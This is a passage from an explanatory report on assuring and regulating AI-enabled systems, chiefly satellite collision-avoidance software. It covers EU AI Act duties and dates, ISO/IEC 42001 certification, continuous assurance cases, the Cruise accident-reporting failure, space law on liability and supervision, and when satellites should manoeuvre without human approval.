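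The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A high-risk system already on the market before its date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off major redesigns, even those that would make the system safer.

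The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters for satellites because many operators sell the same images to armies and relief agencies. If a company uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act can apply to that use.

The high-risk duties match the five principles unevenly:

| Duty on the provider | Principle it mainly serves | What it leaves out |
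| --- | --- | --- |
| Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Non-maleficence, part of justice | How to divide the remaining risk between groups |
| Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | Justice | Unfairness that doesn't come from data |
| Keep technical documents and automatic logs | Explicability, as accountability | Whether anyone reads them |
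| Give the organisation that uses the system clear information about its abilities and limits | Explicability, as understanding | Most people whom the system affects |
| Let people oversee, override and stop the system | Human autonomy | The choices of people who aren't overseeing it |
| Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Non-maleficence | A numerical limit |

The Act has no counterpart to beneficence. Providers must control the harm their systems do, but they do not have to show that the systems do any good, and environmental benefit is mainly left to voluntary commitments. The Act also does not require anyone to assess whether the people who bear the risks share the benefits, which is central to PRAISE's justice argument. Its oversight duty protects the operator's control over the system, which the patients and many of the clinicians in the Dora workshops did not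 have. Other parts of the Act give human autonomy more protection by banning some kinds of manipulation and giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them.

The invented fleet's avoidance software is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not spacecraft in general. The operator could still use the six duties as a checklist, but it should not tell the start-up that the fleet "complies with the AI Act" if those duties never applied.

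For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own system, then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Nobody outside the company has to examine the case beforehand. An operator that wants an independent review usually has to arrange one itself.

Companies will rely on harmonised standards for the details of how to comply. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, but only after the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, and they then aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delay was a major argument for postponing the duties. Until the Commission cites a standard,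 a provider can follow the draft as good practice but has to justify its compliance using the text of the Act, including what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company may show customers a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. To earn one, the company needs an AI policy, assigned roles, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct mistakes. It also explains which of the standard's 38 controls it uses and why it leaves out any others. An outside auditor examines a sample of this work and normally returns every year during the certificate's three-year life.

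The certificate makes it more likely that the organisation investigates complaints, keeps records and knows who is in charge. It doesn't show that a particular model misses fewer than 1 in 429 manoeuvres, because the standard sets no such limit and the auditor doesn't test the model. Two certified companies could tolerate quite different risks, provided each followed its own process.

A customer should read the scope statement, because the organisation chooses what the certificate covers. The invented operator could certify only the office that uses AI to answer customers' emails, then use the certification logo to advertise its satellites. Even with the right scope, the certificate doesn't replace compliance with the AI Act. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre noted that international AI standards tend to focus on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act concerns risks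 to people's health, safety and rights. The European bodies are writing a separate quality standard partly for that reason.

In the invented fleet's assurance case, a certificate could support the claim that the operator will keep investigating missed manoeuvres, but it should not appear as evidence that the satellites rarely miss them.

### Which changes reopen the case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The last phase gets less attention because the product is already in use and no launch depends on it. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into operation because its data, adversaries or surroundings have changed.

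Under JSP 936, a team must repeat its ethical risk assessment when changes to a project's scope or outputs affect its risk. AGORA's text requires tests of old behaviour as well as new after retraining, since a model can lose abilities. If the processor or operating system changes, the team must show again that performance is satisfactory. Teams must also monitor the system's performance and whether it stays within its operating domain, each at an "appropriate" rate. CSIS finds that contracts don't yet state these duties in concrete terms. A buyer could ask a supplier for a monthly error count and a deadline for reporting any breach of the limits.

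The ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 that specifies some of the paperwork. In *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the handbook, Whittaker writes that teams keep a "model card" on each model's purpose, performance and limits, and a "system card" on the risks of the whole system. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle and sets out routes for escalating problems. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

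Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new assessment, and a customer who makes one takes over the provider's duties. A provider can plan some changes in advance, which suits a model that keeps learning, but a plan that allowed every kind of retraining would defeat the purpose of the rule.

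Most rules of this kind start from something the company does to its product. Some of the changes that matter most to the invented fleet happen elsewhere:

| Change | What it undermines | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An update to the avoidance model | The trials on the old version | Keep the old version flying until the new one passes |
| A new supplier of tracking data | The operating domain in which engineers tested the model | Repeat a sample of trials with the new data |
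| The university's satellite loses its thruster | The justice argument | Stop asking it to move and have a person check its approaches |
| Another company launches a large fleet nearby | The limit on missed manoeuvres | Recalculate the limit |

Suppose the new neighbours raise the fleet's yearly approaches from 1,000 to 1,500, with the same average collision probability. The target of 0.001 expected collisions then allows only 1 missed manoeuvre in 450 instead of 1 in 300. If the thrusters still fail once in 1,000 firings, the trained model's share drops from 1 in 429 to 1 in 818. The operator then needs 2,450 trials without a miss instead of 1,284, almost twice as many, even though the software hasn't changed.

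Counting missed manoeuvres in operation also helps, but it can take time to reveal a problem. Suppose the operator reopens the case whenever the fleet misses four or more manoeuvres out of 1,000 in a year. Software that misses 1 in 1,000 would trigger a needless review about once in 50 years. Software that misses 1 in 150, twice the allowed rate, would still have about a 10% chance of not triggering a review that year. The operator therefore can't rely on the count alone. Someone also has to go back over past approaches and decide which ones needed a manoeuvre before the misses can be counted.

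### Linking evidence to claims

Engineers usually work out by hand which parts of an assurance case a change affects. The work is slow and prone to mistakes, and they often play safe by reopening far more than necessary. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose attaching labels to the claims in a GSN diagram so that software can trace the effects. Their method has four steps:

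1. Before deployment, engineers record which model or test result supports each claim, which assumptions it depends on, and what it would cost to replace the evidence.
2. In operation, monitors check the assumptions. If one fails, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. It can do the same when a claim's confidence score falls below a set level, such as 0.95.
3. After a change or a persistent alert, the team collects the logs, incident reports and reopened claims, and sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
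4. The team decides whether to repair each doubtful claim by proof, simulation or manual review, starting from its cost and its importance for safety. New evidence closes the claim and gives it a new version number.

For the invented fleet, one entry might read:

```
G2   The model misses no more than 1 in 429 manoeuvres
     Evidence     1,284 independent trials, software version 3.2
     Assumes      at most 1,000 approaches a year
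     To replace   two weeks of simulation
     Status       REOPENED: 1,500 approaches a year since March
```

Here the record flags the problem that the new neighbours caused. On a software change alone, the entry would still have looked valid.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of the first step. Their tool rewrites the argument automatically when the calculated probabilities of different outcomes change, but engineers still link the analysis that checks the robot's logic by hand. The monitoring and repair steps are a design that nobody has yet tried on a working system, so there is no evidence of how many changes the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Graydon and Holloway found that earlier methods could produce precise confidence scores from implausible arithmetic, and the scores here have the same problem. Monitoring a plain assumption, such as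 the number of approaches, is more useful.

Another limit is that links can show when a claim has lost support, but only a reviewer is likely to notice that the claim leaves something out. The illustrative robot is an example. It patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one dose rate it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for rescue. In both states it ignores its operators, so that nobody can override it unsafely. Taken literally, this means that a person can't stop the robot while it is moving slowly through elevated radiation. An organisation with a rule that any controller may stop the machine would have to change the design, but the software would not flag a conflict, because the evidence matches the specification.

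The same applies to the people a system affects. If the start-up launches a fourth satellite without thrusters, the hypothetical operator's justice argument is reopened only if someone recorded the list of affected satellites as an assumption.

### Cruise's accident report

Incidents are the other main reason to reopen a case, but only if the people responsible hear about them. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The published part of JSP 936 sets no reporting deadline, although the ministry sees reporting AI incidents as a job for working-level officers in each unit.

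The Act's definition requires actual harm, including serious damage to property or the environment. That threshold would be nearly useless for the invented fleet, which would average about one collision in a thousand years if it met its target. The fleet might miss three manoeuvres in a single year, so the operator should report missed manoeuvres to its assessor as well.

A robo-taxi accident in San Francisco shows that a prompt report can still fail. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

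Cruise contacted regulators the next day. Its written report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, described the collision but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the collision. Staff planned to show a video without explaining it, but internet problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody told them what it showed. The investigators found no proof of a plan to deceive. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

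California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled the software in 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete reports. Two months later Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robo-taxi business in December 2024. The fines were tiny compared with the billions General Motors had invested, and losing the permits did far more damage.

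A deadline would not have caught the omission, since Cruise reported within a day. Nor would a general duty to be complete, because NHTSA's reporting order already required one. What Cruise needed was a requirement for somebody to compare the report with the car's own record before it went out:

> A safety officer who doesn't answer to the legal or communications team shall check each accident report before the company submits it. The officer shall compare the report with the vehicle's log, from the first warning until rescuers take over, and confirm in writing that the report includes every contact the vehicle made with a person and every movement it made afterwards.

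Anyone reading the log would almost certainly have noticed the dragging. The officer could still have lied or given in to pressure, but would have had to sign a false statement personally, which is harder than assuming that a colleague would mention the dragging. The car also needed a requirement to stay still after a collision unless it could establish that nobody was underneath. A hazard analysis that examined the command "pull over" in different circumstances would have had a fair chance of showing that this normally safe action is dangerous when someone is under the car.

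The invented operator adopts the reporting rule and adds a yearly test. Its assessor simulates a collision after which the satellite does something that would embarrass the operator, such as firing its thrusters again and scattering more debris. The staff write their report, and the assessor checks whether it includes the second firing.

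## What space operations make harder

The steps from principle to approval are the same for a satellite as for a car, but distance, radiation and orbital mechanics make several of them harder. Investigators could examine the car and its log after the San Francisco accident, but after a collision in orbit, the operator of the hypothetical fleet would have only the data its satellite had already sent down. The wreckage would be travelling at more than 7 kilometres a second.

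### What "a person can override it" can require

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A reply takes just as long, so nobody on Earth can stop a Mars rover from driving off a ledge it detected ten seconds ago. The delay to a satellite in low orbit is only a few milliseconds, but the satellite spends most of its time out of sight of any particular ground station.

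Suppose each satellite in the invented fleet circles the Earth every 95 minutes and has contact with a ground station for 10 minutes of each orbit. One satellite calculates from tracking data already on board that it must manoeuvre before a close approach 30 minutes away. The chance that it has any contact during those 30 minutes is (10 + 30) / 95, or about 42%, so in about 58% of such cases operators cannot overrule its decision.

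Gaps in contact make it harder to write effective requirements. The fleet's requirement for human autonomy gives a satellite one minute to cancel a manoeuvre after receiving a staff veto. A satellite that receives the veto two hours late, after it has moved, still meets that requirement. A better requirement would count from when staff send the veto, set the share of vetoes that must arrive in time, and specify what the satellite does without contact. More ground stations or a relay satellite would help more vetoes arrive in time, at a cost.

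*Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025), a policy brief from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, recommends keeping a person "in the loop" where delays are short. For deep space, where nobody can intervene in real time, it recommends a person "on the loop", with strong safeguards. A satellite in low orbit fits neither case well between contacts, because it is close enough for short delays but has no link to its operators.

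*Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law and not a formal position of the institute, warns that governments may disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires. One might insist on human supervision throughout, while another might accept responsible programming as sufficient. Good programming may be all that is possible during an emergency near Mars, but an operator shouldn't describe it as an override.

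### Radiation and limited computing

Charged particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the effect on a trained model depends on which bit flips. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

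Radiation weakens the evidence from ground tests because it can alter a model's weights. The invented fleet's 1,284 trials without a miss were run on the model as it left training, not on a copy with altered weights. Engineers can use error-correcting memory, check the weights regularly and reload them, or run three copies and take a majority vote. They can also flip bits deliberately during testing and count the dangerous decisions that result.

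Running three copies takes about three times the computing power, and many spacecraft have little to spare. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs at up to 200 megahertz, less than a tenth of the clock speed of a modern phone. Some satellites in low orbit carry faster commercial chips, but these usually tolerate less radiation.

Explicability is also harder to achieve in space. UNOOSA wants companies to keep logs of their systems' decisions, and asks researchers for explanation methods that suit space hardware and limited communications. Sending a log to the ground takes transmission time that the operator could use for images. The operator may be unable to retrieve anything after an accident, so it has to decide beforehand which facts an investigator would need and send those down regularly.

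### Little failure data and no repairs

An engineer who wants to know how often avoidance software leads to a collision in orbit has almost no cases to study. ESA (2026) reports an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades. The average drops to 1.5 when ESA accounts for how long the fragments last, and to 0.4 without systematic and unexplained events. Most debris comes from causes other than collisions, such as faulty propulsion. The first accidental collision between two intact satellites, the American Iridium 33 and the defunct Russian Cosmos 2251, happened only in 2009.

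Avoidance manoeuvres don't make up for the lack of collision data, because after a manoeuvre nobody learns whether the satellites would have hit each other. Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2026. If each had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring, together they would have prevented an average of only 0.06 collisions. The real figure is probably higher, since many approaches exceed the threshold, but it can't be calculated from the number of manoeuvres alone. Few other operators have to publish even that number, which SpaceX complains about. The shortage of data makes it harder both to estimate the risk and to show that a system meets its target.

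Operators can send a satellite new software, but they can almost never replace a broken part. SpaceX lists four satellites that it could not dispose of properly because of suspected hardware failures. In each case it removed the sensitive components from future designs, but this does not help satellites already in orbit. One of the four failed at an altitude of about 460 kilometres and will take an estimated 0.81 years to fall, and other operators have to avoid it until then.

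SpaceX also retires satellites early when it expects their hardware to become unreliable, and it removed hundreds from service in those six months for various reasons. Early retirement is easier for a company with thousands of satellites than for a university with one.

Approval is hard to withdraw in space because satellites can't be repaired in orbit. A robo-taxi company that loses its permit can park its cars. If a thruster fails in the hypothetical fleet, the satellite leaves its operating domain permanently but remains a collision hazard. The operator can limit this harm before launch by choosing an altitude from which a dead satellite falls quickly. ESA requires its own projects to clear low orbit within five years of the end of a mission, while the older international limit is 25 years.

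### Debris and the people who had no say

By April 2026, surveillance networks had catalogued more than 40,000 objects in orbit, mostly larger than 10 centimetres, according to the German Aerospace Center's page *Collision avoidance*. Smaller pieces can also destroy a satellite. According to ESA, operators commonly aim to dispose of 90% of their satellites successfully, but this will not reduce the amount of debris, and the rate needs to approach 100%. At 90%, the hypothetical operator would leave 20 dead satellites for others to avoid.

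Some debris reaches the ground. ESA counted 1,200 intact objects that re-entered the atmosphere in 2025. The risk to any one person remains extremely low, but ESA expects total casualties to grow in the long term unless designers adopt safer measures. If each of the 1,200 re-entries carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty, which is the common limit, there would be 0.12 casualties a year on average, or about one every eight years. The actual risk may differ because many small satellites burn up completely and some large objects exceed the limit.

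This affects the argument that a fleet is ethically acceptable. Future users of the orbits and anyone a fragment might hit in 2040 can't negotiate with the hypothetical operator. A requirement that directly lowers the risk, such as a limit on how long a dead satellite stays in orbit, protects them better than a more elaborate consultation.

### How operators avoid collisions today

The US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron screens predicted orbits for close approaches and publishes warnings on Space-Track.org. Starlink satellites have an onboard avoidance system that acts on such warnings. DLR reports that many organisations still rely on staff on call to start a manoeuvre, and considers automation essential as close approaches become more frequent.

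Starlink satellites now make more than 355,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres a year, over three times the number in 2024, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The counts partly reflect the company's caution, because it had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, as de Selding pointed out in 2025 in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The increase therefore doesn't mean that orbits became three times as dangerous.

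The European Space Agency works on a much smaller scale. It made 28 avoidance manoeuvres across its fleet in 2018, though that figure is old. Its rules allow a threshold just below 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times Starlink's. ESA (2025) says that more events trigger avoidance procedures each year. Its CREAM project is developing automated collision avoidance (Innovation News Network, *space debris*, August 2025).

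False alarms are one reason to automate collision avoidance. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, cite 2019 figures showing that operators spent €14 million a year on avoiding collisions, although 99% of the predictions were false alerts. That percentage alone doesn't show that the warnings were bad. If an operator manoeuvres whenever the risk of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, nearly all the approaches it avoids would have ended harmlessly, but the manoeuvres may still be worthwhile.

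SpaceX also reports 22 cases in six months in which a satellite didn't reduce the risk as intended. It gives these causes:

- inconsistent radar tracking of the other object: 12
- newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly: 5
- an outage of Space-Track.org: 3
- another operator's predicted path that was inaccurate or missing: 2

That is about one failure per 9,400 manoeuvres, and SpaceX attributes none of them to its own software or thrusters. It says some operators publish physically impossible paths, such as a suborbital path for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. Testing a trained model on clean recorded data would not reveal these problems.

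The operator of the invented fleet made this mistake when it divided its limit on missed manoeuvres between the thrusters and the model, leaving no allowance for missing or bad data. If data problems caused one miss in 9,400, the model's share of the limit would fall from 1 in 429 to 1 in 449, and the operator would need 1,344 trials without a miss instead of 1,284. A small operator with fewer sources of tracking data might need a much larger allowance.

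### Two satellites that both move, or both wait

When two satellites that can manoeuvre approach each other, one of them usually has to move and the other has to stay on its predicted path:

| | Satellite B waits | Satellite B moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite A waits | The danger remains | A's predicted path stays valid and B avoids it |
| Satellite A moves | B's predicted path stays valid and A avoids it | The danger may remain or get worse |

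Two satellites at risk of colliding need an agreed way to act differently, such as a rule about which one gives way. Better software on each satellite isn't enough without one. If both follow the same program, can't communicate, and each independently moves with probability q, the chance that exactly one moves is 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 50%. Airliners' collision avoidance systems exchange signals so that one climbs while the other descends, but satellites have no universal equivalent.

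In 2019, ESA and SpaceX nearly both failed to act on a collision risk. When the estimated risk of a collision between ESA's Aeolus satellite and a Starlink satellite was about 1 in 50,000, both operators decided not to move their satellites. The estimate later rose to about 1 in 600, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its staff from seeing the new messages. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September. If ESA had assumed that SpaceX would act, both satellites might have stayed on course.

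SpaceX now often divides responsibility by time when another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits. The passing satellite has the first chance to move, well before the approach. If it doesn't reduce the risk enough, the Starlink satellite can move later. These two chances to avoid a collision aren't independent, because bad tracking data or an outage at Space-Track.org could affect both. If the first operator fails to act in 1 case in 100 and the second in 1 in 1,000, both fail in 1 case in 100,000 only if the failures are unrelated.

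The arrangement also requires the first operator to publish its new path. SpaceX says Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predicted paths nor contact details. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that the company's proposed solution depends on its rivals' cooperation. The International Institute of Space Law's working group suggests starting with shared data standards and agreements between countries, and eventually creating an international space traffic authority modelled on those for aviation and shipping. That would take years of diplomacy, but two operators can agree on a rule much sooner.

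Such a rule has to be precise. In the invented example, the fleet always gives way outside the university's office hours, and the two take turns at other times. It is the university's turn when a warning arrives at 4.50 p.m. on Friday for an approach on Saturday. The university goes by the time of the warning and the fleet by the time of the approach, so both move. If the warning arrives on Sunday for an approach on Monday morning, the same misunderstanding makes both wait. The operators can prevent this misunderstanding by using the time of the approach and requiring the university to confirm its manoeuvre 12 hours beforehand. If no confirmation arrives, the fleet moves and the university stays put.

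### Who supervises and who pays

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise a company's activities. In most other areas of international law, a state isn't responsible for a private company's actions unless the state had a duty to prevent them.

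The treaty doesn't define the appropriate state. The International Institute of Space Law's working group imagines a satellite with its operator in one country, its AI developed and maintained by a company in a second, the server running that AI in a third, and a data centre in a fourth. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible, since it may be the only one able to supervise the software. Others preferred the operator's state. This is more practical because that state already has a company to license, but its regulator will need contractual access to the developer's evidence. Continual supervision should also cover updates. If the invented fleet changes its software every month, a licence based only on the version at launch will soon no longer match the system in use.

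The 1972 Liability Convention covers compensation between states. A "launching state" is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, and it keeps that status even if the satellite changes owner in orbit. The launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, without proof of fault. Canada used the convention to claim clean-up costs after Cosmos 954, a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, scattered radioactive debris over Canadian territory in 1978, and eventually received C$3 million.

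For damage in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault, which the convention doesn't define. Suppose one of the invented fleet's satellites fails to move and destroys one of the start-up's. The start-up can't use the convention itself, so its government has to bring the claim. The convention doesn't apply if the start-up belongs to the country that launched the fleet's satellite. Otherwise, the government has to show that the launching state, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Evidence of what happened in orbit is scarce and expensive. Reading the network's weights wouldn't explain why the network didn't move the satellite, and a network can't be careless in the way a person can.

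The claimant can still look for fault in human decisions, such as the errors in programming, testing and deployment that the working group mentions. An assurance case could therefore become evidence in a dispute. It might show that the operator tested each update properly, or kept flying with tracking data older than its own limit allowed, but the operator holds nearly all these records.

Pagallo, Bassi and Durante (2023), in *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space*, suggest borrowing from debates about AI liability on Earth. One option is stricter liability for whoever makes or operates a system. Another is to reverse the burden of proof in some cases, such as when information is missing because nobody logged it. They also discuss compensation funds for victims who can't identify or collect from whoever harmed them, as often happens after a cyberattack.

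The International Institute of Space Law's working group puts the main responsibility on the operator, which would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance, with an international fund to cover larger losses. Liability would pass to the new owner if a satellite changed hands, while contracts would hold developers responsible for design defects. The proposals help the start-up in different situations:

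| Proposal | When it helps | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed burden of proof | The operator has lost or never kept its logs | A thorough-looking file may be enough to escape liability |
| Strict liability | The start-up knows whose satellite hit it but can't prove fault | It is harder to apply when both satellites could have moved |
| Compulsory insurance | The operator can't pay | Insurers will limit their cover |
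| Compensation fund | Nobody can tell whose debris caused the damage | Careful operators subsidise careless ones unless contributions reflect risk |

Strict liability with compulsory insurance is the best rule when a manoeuvrable satellite hits one that can't manoeuvre. The victim could not have prevented the collision, and a careful operator's insurance should be cheap if its risk is as low as it claims. When both satellites could manoeuvre, some inquiry into fault is hard to avoid, but an operator that kept no logs should have to prove that it acted properly.

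Graham and colleagues propose an extra protocol to the convention that would clarify terms such as "fault" and include software in the definition of a space object. They also discuss a public register of AI-enabled satellites listing each model's purpose, maker and training data. They note that the UN has produced no new space treaty since 1979, that a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and that companies may not want to disclose their models. They expect national law, insurance and industry standards to fill the gaps for the foreseeable future. In *Navigating AI-lien Terrain*, a later version of the paper, Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2024) call their work a preliminary foundation for discussion.

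### Voluntary practice and the case for rules

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability for satellite operators, including foreign companies that serve the EU market. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal and can change it. Under the Commission's text, it would apply from 1 January 2030. An operator can use the proposal as a guide to what regulators may ask for, but shouldn't claim to comply with it as if it were already in force.

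Graham's doctoral research at Swinburne University of Technology was part of a project to develop an industry standard for AI in space, with partners including the consultancy EY and the Australian research agency CSIRO (Swinburne, *How Australia's helping to fight the snowballing threat of space junk*, 2021). His survey and interviews suggest that waiting for companies to act voluntarily won't be enough, since awareness of responsible AI had led to little practice. Participants expected to prioritize responsible AI only if they had to, but worried that rules would be burdensome, too prescriptive or soon out of date. According to ADM+S, Graham recommends binding rules that become stricter as the risk rises, supported by international standards and training.

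The survey's 103 respondents weren't chosen at random. For example, NZTech, a New Zealand technology industry body, published an open invitation to members of its AI Forum. Members of such a group probably know more about AI policy than the average satellite engineer, so the survey may overstate awareness. That would make it more worrying that even these respondents had put little into practice.

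UNOOSA asks governments to promote safety cases before deployment and reports after incidents. It also suggests an international code of practice that would make traceable decisions, human oversight and fail-safe behaviour mandatory. It says companies should publish safety assessments and be able to reverse a faulty update. These requests are sensible, but UNOOSA only asks states to "consider" adopting the code, and doesn't specify who would review a safety case or what counts as an incident. An operator of the kind Graham describes could agree with every recommendation without funding the work needed to follow it.

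SpaceX publishes its avoidance failures and wants the US regulator to require the same of every operator, because disclosure by only one company can mislead people about which fleets are dangerous. A regulator could start by requiring counts of missed manoeuvres and their causes, which would be cheaper to produce than a full safety case and would help others estimate their own risks.

### When the machine should decide

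Workload is a weaker argument for automation than it first appears, because a large company could pay people to approve every manoeuvre. Starlink satellites made one about every 76 seconds in the half-year to May 2026. If each approval took a person ten minutes, the work would take about 190 hours a day, or 24 people on eight-hour shifts. However, those people might soon approve everything without much thought.

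Limited contact and short notice are better reasons to let a satellite manoeuvre without a person's approval. Suppose that in 50 of the invented fleet's 1,000 approaches a year, a satellite detects only 30 minutes beforehand that it has to move. It would be out of contact in 58% of those cases, so requiring approval would cause the fleet to miss about 29 manoeuvres a year, when its limit is about three. At the average collision probability of 3 in 10,000, those misses alone would add 0.0087 expected collisions a year, almost nine times the operator's target, and make people outside the fleet less safe.

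Delegation can also let a satellite wait for a better prediction, which may show that it doesn't need to move. If staff can reach it only at certain times, they may have to order a manoeuvre early, on poor tracking data. However, waiting gives the operators of nearby satellites less notice, and a late manoeuvre needs more propellant to create the same distance.

Pagallo and colleagues consider it obvious that machine autonomy should increase in some space operations, such as managing large constellations and steering rovers. They propose a "principle of equality", under which a robot sometimes has to meet only the standard expected of a human. Their example is a passenger who develops peritonitis, a dangerous abdominal infection, between Mars and the Moon. If a robot surgeon were allowed to operate only if it was better than a human one, the patient might die without treatment. They make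 exceptions to the principle, with stricter standards for some safety duties and perhaps looser ones for privacy on long missions.

The surgeon example is persuasive because the patient bears the risk and also gets the benefit. With collision avoidance, much of the risk falls on other people. There the principle has the same weakness as the railway rule GAMAB, since software that only matches the staff it replaces can still miss too many manoeuvres. The software also has to be compared with a human working under the same conditions. A controller with a perfect link and plenty of time may outperform it, but no such controller is available 30 minutes before an approach on the far side of the Earth.

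The operator should therefore test both on the same recorded approaches, giving staff only the contact times they would have in operation. For the invented fleet, staff might then review manoeuvres planned at least a day ahead, while the satellite decides alone when time is short. UNOOSA wants any system that can change a spacecraft's state to have a fail-safe, such as a switch to safe mode or a confirmed handover to a person. Neither works for a satellite that is out of contact 30 minutes before a possible collision, so its fail-safe has to be the backup's avoidance manoeuvre. Operators of neighbouring satellites need to know that manoeuvre in advance.
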